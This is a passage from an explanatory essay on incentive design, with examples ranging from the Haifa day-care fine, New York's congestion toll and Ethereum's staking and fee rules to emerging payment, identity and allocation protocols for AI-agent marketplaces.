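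The other explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a purchase. Parents who had tried not to take advantage of a teacher's patience could now buy extra care at about the normal price, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, people who earned 0.1 shekels for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who were offered no payment for them. This fits the idea that mentioning money changes how people see a task, but the day-care data cannot show which explanation is right.

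K-implementation assumes that a payment adds to what people already stand to gain or lose and changes nothing else. In Haifa, the fine also changed what parents believed or how they felt about being late. A designer working only from the original payoffs would have predicted less lateness.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the original day-care experiment could have happened as described, in remarks that Econlib reproduces. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated it at ten centres and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to phone them. Lateness stayed level at the four centres without a fine. It rose again at the six with one, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. In online surveys, by contrast, people with no actual child to collect said that an imaginary day-care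 fine would make them late less often.

Fines have also reduced lateness. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. They credit the design of the scheme. The town consulted parents first and explained that it was fining lateness because of the trouble it caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents could not conclude that a small fine was the worst that could happen.

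This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Haifa, because Deschamps and Pénin compare one year with the next and have no control group. Parents in Asnières were also late less often before the fine, for about 0.6% of collections compared with roughly 5% in Haifa. Late collections cost the town only about €9,000 in 2012, or less than €5 each.

The timing of a payment may matter too. In the *Fee vs Fine* experiment, participants could take money but faced a penalty for taking it. A fee paid beforehand reduced the total they took, but an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. Some people took more when they faced a penalty and others stopped taking anything, so an average can hide opposite responses.

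### New York's congestion charge

Since January 2025, drivers have had to pay a toll, $9 at peak times, to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's subways and buses, spends the revenue on public transport. Devices above the streets detect each vehicle, but they cannot measure what a trip is worth to the driver or exactly how much delay it causes.

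CiTTi Magazine reports that traffic fell 11% in the first year. Between January and September 2025, ridership on bus routes serving the zone was 8% higher than a year earlier, and daily subway trips into it were 9% higher. Some drivers probably switched to public transport, but these figures alone cannot show how many passengers would have come anyway.

Simple comparisons with earlier years can also understate the toll's effect. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* uses about 200 million trip records to show that speeds in the zone fell by an average of 5% a year from 2022 to 2024. If speeds would have fallen another 5% in 2025 without the toll, and the toll raised them 11% above that level, a comparison with 2024 would show a rise of only about 5% (0.95 × 1.11 ≈ 1.05).

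*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* uses traffic data from Google Maps to estimate how speeds in New York would have changed without the toll, and finds that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, shows that New York's speeds stayed close to those of comparison cities until the toll began, then rose well above them. This is good evidence that the toll caused the change, although only one city had the toll and it was not chosen at random.

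Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that drivers use to reach it. Untolled trips vastly outnumber tolled ones, so even small improvements on these roads can add up to a large benefit. In a later paper, economists found that ambulances also responded faster, as Gioino (2026) reports in *New York's congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times*.

The evidence conflicts on whether congestion pricing in New York City reduced pollution. The first version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimated that vehicle emissions fell throughout the metropolitan area. The revised version finds little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of pedestrians. *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025) describes research that found cleaner air in all five boroughs and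 beyond.

Many of the drivers who pay may be worse off, at least before they benefit from better public transport. A 30-minute journey within the zone now takes about 27 minutes, so a driver who pays $9 to save three minutes gains only if an hour is worth more than about $180 to them. The MTA reports that drivers who pass through the worst bottlenecks save up to 15 minutes each way. A commuter who saves half an hour a day for $9 gains if an hour is worth more than $18 to them.

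The toll raised over $550 million in its first year after operating costs, according to the MTA, which is using the income to support $15 billion of transport projects. Vital City's analyst had projected about $60 million a month, at least $10 million more than the MTA was reporting. When an incentive also has to raise money, its designer's two aims can conflict, because every driver who stays away reduces both traffic and revenue.

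### The cost of keeping the toll

New York Governor Kathy Hochul indefinitely delayed an earlier version of the city's congestion toll in June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to start. After the $9 version began, two suburban counties argued in court that it was discriminatory and violated drivers' right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). A federal appeals court ruled against them in July 2026 (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*).

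The federal government was a more serious opponent, because it had approved the toll and then tried to revoke its approval. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that a judge declared this attempt unlawful in the spring. New York's agencies argued on appeal that the government could not abandon a cooperative agreement without justification, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*.

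The dispute was still active at the end of November 2026. On 24 November, Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) reported a ruling in the city's favour, but six days later Meyer and Colon's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) described the federal case as still before a judge. By then the federal government was offering other cities $100 million in grants for traffic schemes that could include similar tolls.

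These legal fights were a drawback of the incentive that an estimate of its effect on speed leaves out. A designer whose authority depends on someone else's permission also has to convince the people who pay that the charge will last. Drivers who expect a court to cancel a toll next month have little reason to move house, change jobs or sell their cars.

### Trading programs that race each other

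For decades, stock exchanges have set rules for software with different owners. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews how these rules have changed. On most exchanges, the program that responds first to news can trade against prices that others have not yet updated. Each firm therefore spends money on speed, although all of them would be better off if none did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

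An exchange can remove this race without paying anyone if it collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at a single price. A program whose order arrives a microsecond early gains nothing. Taiwan's stock exchange used such batches until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Lee, Riccò and Wang, whose study Aldridge describes, found that after the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices reflected information better. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in smaller stocks. The batches had therefore protected some traders from the race but made the market as a whole work less well.

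Traders can also move to whichever venue suits them. In Europe, periodic auctions grew after regulators capped trading in dark pools, which hide orders until they trade. A 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their prices from elsewhere, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of the main market's prices. Some traders had apparently found a substitute for dark pools.

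### Ethereum's rewards and penalties

Ethereum is a public ledger of payments and programs that thousands of computers maintain together. Its developers publish the rules but do not own the computers or choose who takes part, so the rules have to make honest work profitable for strangers.

Since 2022, Ethereum has relied on *validators*, whose owners deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. Validators take turns proposing the next block of transactions and vote on each other's blocks. They earn new ether for doing this on time, and they lose roughly as much for a missed vote as they would have earned for a timely one.

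A validator that signs contradictory votes or blocks pays a much larger penalty. Both messages carry its signature, so anyone can prove the offence without an investigation. Most of the penalty depends on how many others offend at around the same time. If validators holding a share s of all deposits commit this offence within a few weeks, each one loses roughly the fraction

min(1, 3s)

of its deposit. With s at 1%, the loss is about 3%, but with s at one third, it is the whole deposit. An attacker needs at least a third of all deposits to make the network confirm two conflicting histories, so the rule is lenient towards one owner's faulty software and ruinous for an attack on the network.

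The rewards also regulate how many owners join. The yearly return on each deposited ether is inversely proportional to the square root of total deposits, so if deposits quadruple, the return halves. Owners with better uses for their money then have reason to withdraw it, so the designers don't need to ask them what return they would accept.

Users pay a separate fee for space in a block. Under the rule that Ethereum adopted in 2021, the *base fee* b changes after every block to

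b′ = b × [1 + ⅛ × (g − g\*)/g\*],

where g is the amount of computation in the block and g\* is the target. A full block holds twice the target, so it raises the fee by 12.5%. Ten full blocks in a row, which take about two minutes, raise it to 1.125¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 times its starting level. Like New York's toll, the fee discourages use when space is scarce, but it adjusts automatically.

The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to validators, which prevents secret discounts. Suppose the fee is 5 and a user would pay only 4. If the validator kept the fee, it could include the transaction and privately return 2, so the user would gain 1 and the validator would earn 3. Because the network destroys the 5, the validator would have to give the user at least 1 of its own money. As with the VCG rule, the designer protects the incentive by letting money leave the group.

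### Private payments for a place in the queue

The base fee prices space in a block but not a transaction's position within it. Aldridge explains that a specialised *block builder* chooses the transactions and their order every 12 seconds. The builder sees transactions before they take effect and can insert its own trades. People call the profit from this control *maximal extractable value*.

Many trades on Ethereum go through an automated pool that holds two currencies and keeps the product of their amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and a user buys tokens with $1,000. The pool then holds $11,000 and 1,000,000/11,000 ≈ 90.9 tokens, so the user receives about 9.1 tokens.

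A builder that sees this order can profit from it with a *sandwich attack*. It spends $1,000 first and takes the 9.1 tokens the user would have received, so the user's purchase brings only about 7.6 tokens, or 17% fewer. That purchase raises the price again, and the builder immediately sells its tokens back for about $1,180, making $180 with almost no risk.

An outside trader who finds such an opportunity may pay the builder privately for the right position in the block. Builders also compete to have validators propose their blocks, and share some of the profit with the validators to win. A rule that sets the price of space cannot stop these payments, because they buy a position in the block or a validator's choice of builder, rather than space itself. Users can avoid some attacks by sending orders privately to a builder they trust, but then they depend on that builder's honesty, and other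 builders have less information to compete with.

Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2022), whose work Aldridge cites, estimated that traders extracted about $540 million over 32 months, before Ethereum introduced validators. The largest single opportunity was worth more than 600 times the normal reward for producing a block. When a past block holds that much profit, the party proposing the next block may earn more by trying to replace it than by honestly building on it, a danger Daian and colleagues had warned about in 2020.

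Users can limit their losses by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If the user in the example insists on at least 9 tokens, the builder can spend only about $53 in advance, and its profit falls from $180 to about $11. Other proposals fill all the trades in a block at one price, so their sequence no longer matters, or hide orders until they are filled. Aldridge, who has ties to a company developing a system with hidden orders, acknowledges that it is still unclear how owners would behave in such systems.

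### Rewards that attract many identities

Ethereum rewards validators roughly in proportion to the ether deposited, so owners gain little by posing as several people, as false-name bidders do in auctions. An owner who deposits 3,200 ether through 100 validators earns about the same per ether as an owner who deposits 32 ether through one. Because one owner can run many validators, the number of validators is a poor guide to the number of owners.

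When a designer pays per account, an owner can profit by opening many accounts. New blockchain services, for example, often give free tokens to early users. If each account receives tokens worth $50 and costs $2 to set up, an owner with 1,000 accounts makes $48,000. If the service divides a fixed sum, the extra accounts also reduce what other users receive. A fund of $1 million would pay 10,000 honest users $100 each. If one owner adds another 10,000 accounts, that owner takes half the fund and each honest user gets $50.

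AI agents make it easier to run many convincing accounts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had roughly 88 agents for every person researchers could identify, so a service that paid each agent a welcome bonus would pay the average person about 88 times.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. BrightID bases this on a person's connections to people it has already verified, while Worldcoin scans the person's iris. Either could stop one person from registering 1,000 times, but neither could by itself stop that person from renting credentials from 999 others. If renting a credential costs $10 and each account earns $50, the person still makes $40 on each rented account.

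Paying in proportion to deposits makes extra identities pointless, but it gives most of the rewards to people who are already rich. A designer who wants to treat people equally therefore has to verify them, which costs money and reduces their privacy.

### What AI agents can use in late 2026

Companies have built much of the infrastructure that agents need to buy things from each other. The *Model Context Protocol*, which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched *x402*, which lets software pay for online services without an account with the seller. A server responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a payment and sends the request again. A third party checks and settles the payment before the server delivers.

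The table separates working services from specifications and ideas. It draws on Aldridge and on *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which lists the protocols available in November 2026.

| What agents need | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to tools** | Model Context Protocol | Released standard |
| **Payment without an account** | x402 | Launched |
| **Proof that a user authorised a purchase** | Google's AP2 | Published specification, version 0.2 |
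| **Identity within a company's systems** | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Available service |
| **Public identity and reputation** | ERC-8004 | Draft standard |
| **Payment held until someone approves the work** | ERC-8183 | Specification |
| **A rule for sharing scarce resources** | No common standard | Proposals and simulations |

ERC-8004 would let owners register agents on Ethereum, along with customer reviews and the results of independent checks. But *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that this infrastructure does not necessarily connect each identity to a verified owner. Suppose an agent's good record is worth $50 in future business. If its owner can make $80 by cheating a customer and then register a new agent for almost nothing, the risk of losing that business does not deter the cheating.

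Escrow depends less on reputation. Under ERC-8183, a client deposits the payment before work begins, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money or the client gets a refund. This prevents a client from taking the work without paying, but it depends heavily on the evaluator. Suppose a job pays $10 and honest work costs the provider $6, for a profit of $4. If worthless output costs nothing to produce and the evaluator accepts it half the time, cheating earns $5 on average, more than honest work.

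The basic escrow returns the client's money but does not fine the provider, so a deposit from the provider would help. If the provider loses a deposit of d whenever the evaluator rejects its work, cheating earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × d, which is less than $4 once d exceeds $2.

Existing marketplaces impose even fewer penalties. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, where agents can already advertise and receive payments. Customers can see an agent's star rating and how often others have used it, but the marketplace cannot enforce a guarantee of service and lacks automated pricing and insurance. Language-model agents used reputation poorly in laboratory games, so ratings alone may have little effect. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) says it is unclear whether blockchain-based systems like Agentverse are mature enough for agents to trade securely.

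### The missing rule for who gets what

Aldridge finds that the new protocols let an agent reach a service, pay for it and identify itself, but do not determine which agent gets a scarce item that several want. In the restaurant reservation example, ten agents could all find and afford the same table. If the restaurant accepts the first request, owners will compete on speed, as stock traders do.

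One obstacle is how much information agents would have to report. A conventional mechanism might ask each agent to rank hundreds of products. Aldridge proposes that agents report only how much their owners care about a few features, such as price and battery life. A program finds the combination of features on which the products differ most, scores every agent and product on it, and matches them in order of score.

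Aldridge tested the method with ten simulated shopping agents and ten pairs of headphones. In one case, the total value to the shoppers was 99.1% of the maximum, but one shopper did worse than its average under random assignment and could have gained by misreporting its preferences. Across 100 simulated markets, the share of agents that did worse than their random average fell from 50.3% under random assignment to 15.6% with the method. The method still does not meet the participation constraint or guarantee truthful reports, and nobody has yet shown that it works with real owners.

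Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same budget of a special currency, which their agents could spend on shared resources such as computing power. They want an outcome where nobody prefers another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. The first buys a hotel room by the beach for 60 and the second buys a room near the station for 30, so they have 40 and 70 left. Neither envies the other if the first user values the beach room at least 30 credits more than the station room, and the second values it at most 30 credits more.

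Equal budgets do not make the agents equally capable. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that better AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and a more capable agent might also bid more skilfully. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need another way to have their preferences count. False identities would defeat the scheme, because each would come with a new budget.

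Tomašev and colleagues also suggest *mission economies*, in which markets reward agents for progress towards a public goal, such as limiting climate change. They acknowledge that earlier mission-oriented policies have often produced little or had unintended effects. A designer would need a measure of progress that agents could not satisfy without doing the intended work, and the public would have to agree on the goal.

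Their proposals for enforcement are closer to current technology. A marketplace could sign a digital credential confirming that an agent had completed its past jobs, and later customers could check the signature. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, or even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Exclusion would then be a real penalty, but only if owners could not easily return under a new name.

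Tomašev and colleagues also recommend limiting how easily money and shocks pass between agent markets and the ordinary economy. A separate currency, for instance, could slow the spread of a crash. But an incentive works only if the owner values the reward, so credits that nobody can exchange for anything useful would have little effect.

### Evidence from working systems and from experiments

Working systems can reveal responses that designers never thought to model. Parents treated a fine as a price, traders moved to a different kind of auction, and block builders found a way to sell positions in a queue. Working systems also show what it takes to introduce an incentive and keep it in place, because real drivers, unlike simulated ones, can ask a court to abolish a toll.

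In a laboratory market, experimenters can find out what happens without the incentive by running the market again and changing one rule at a time. They also know who owns every agent and what each one earned, which owners would normally hide. On Ethereum, for example, anyone can read the completed transactions, but not the private agreements behind them or a full list of the accounts that one person controls.

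The operator of an agent marketplace could combine these advantages by introducing a penalty for a random half of its agents, as Gneezy and Rustichini did with day-care centres. But agents compete for customers, so a penalty on some affects the others. Suppose each agent in the penalised half loses 10 sales to an agent in the other half. The two groups would differ by 20 sales per agent even though total sales had not changed, and a penalty on every agent might not have changed anyone's sales. The operator could avoid this mistake by assigning the penalty at random to whole marketplaces with separate customers, but it would need enough marketplaces to make a fair comparison.
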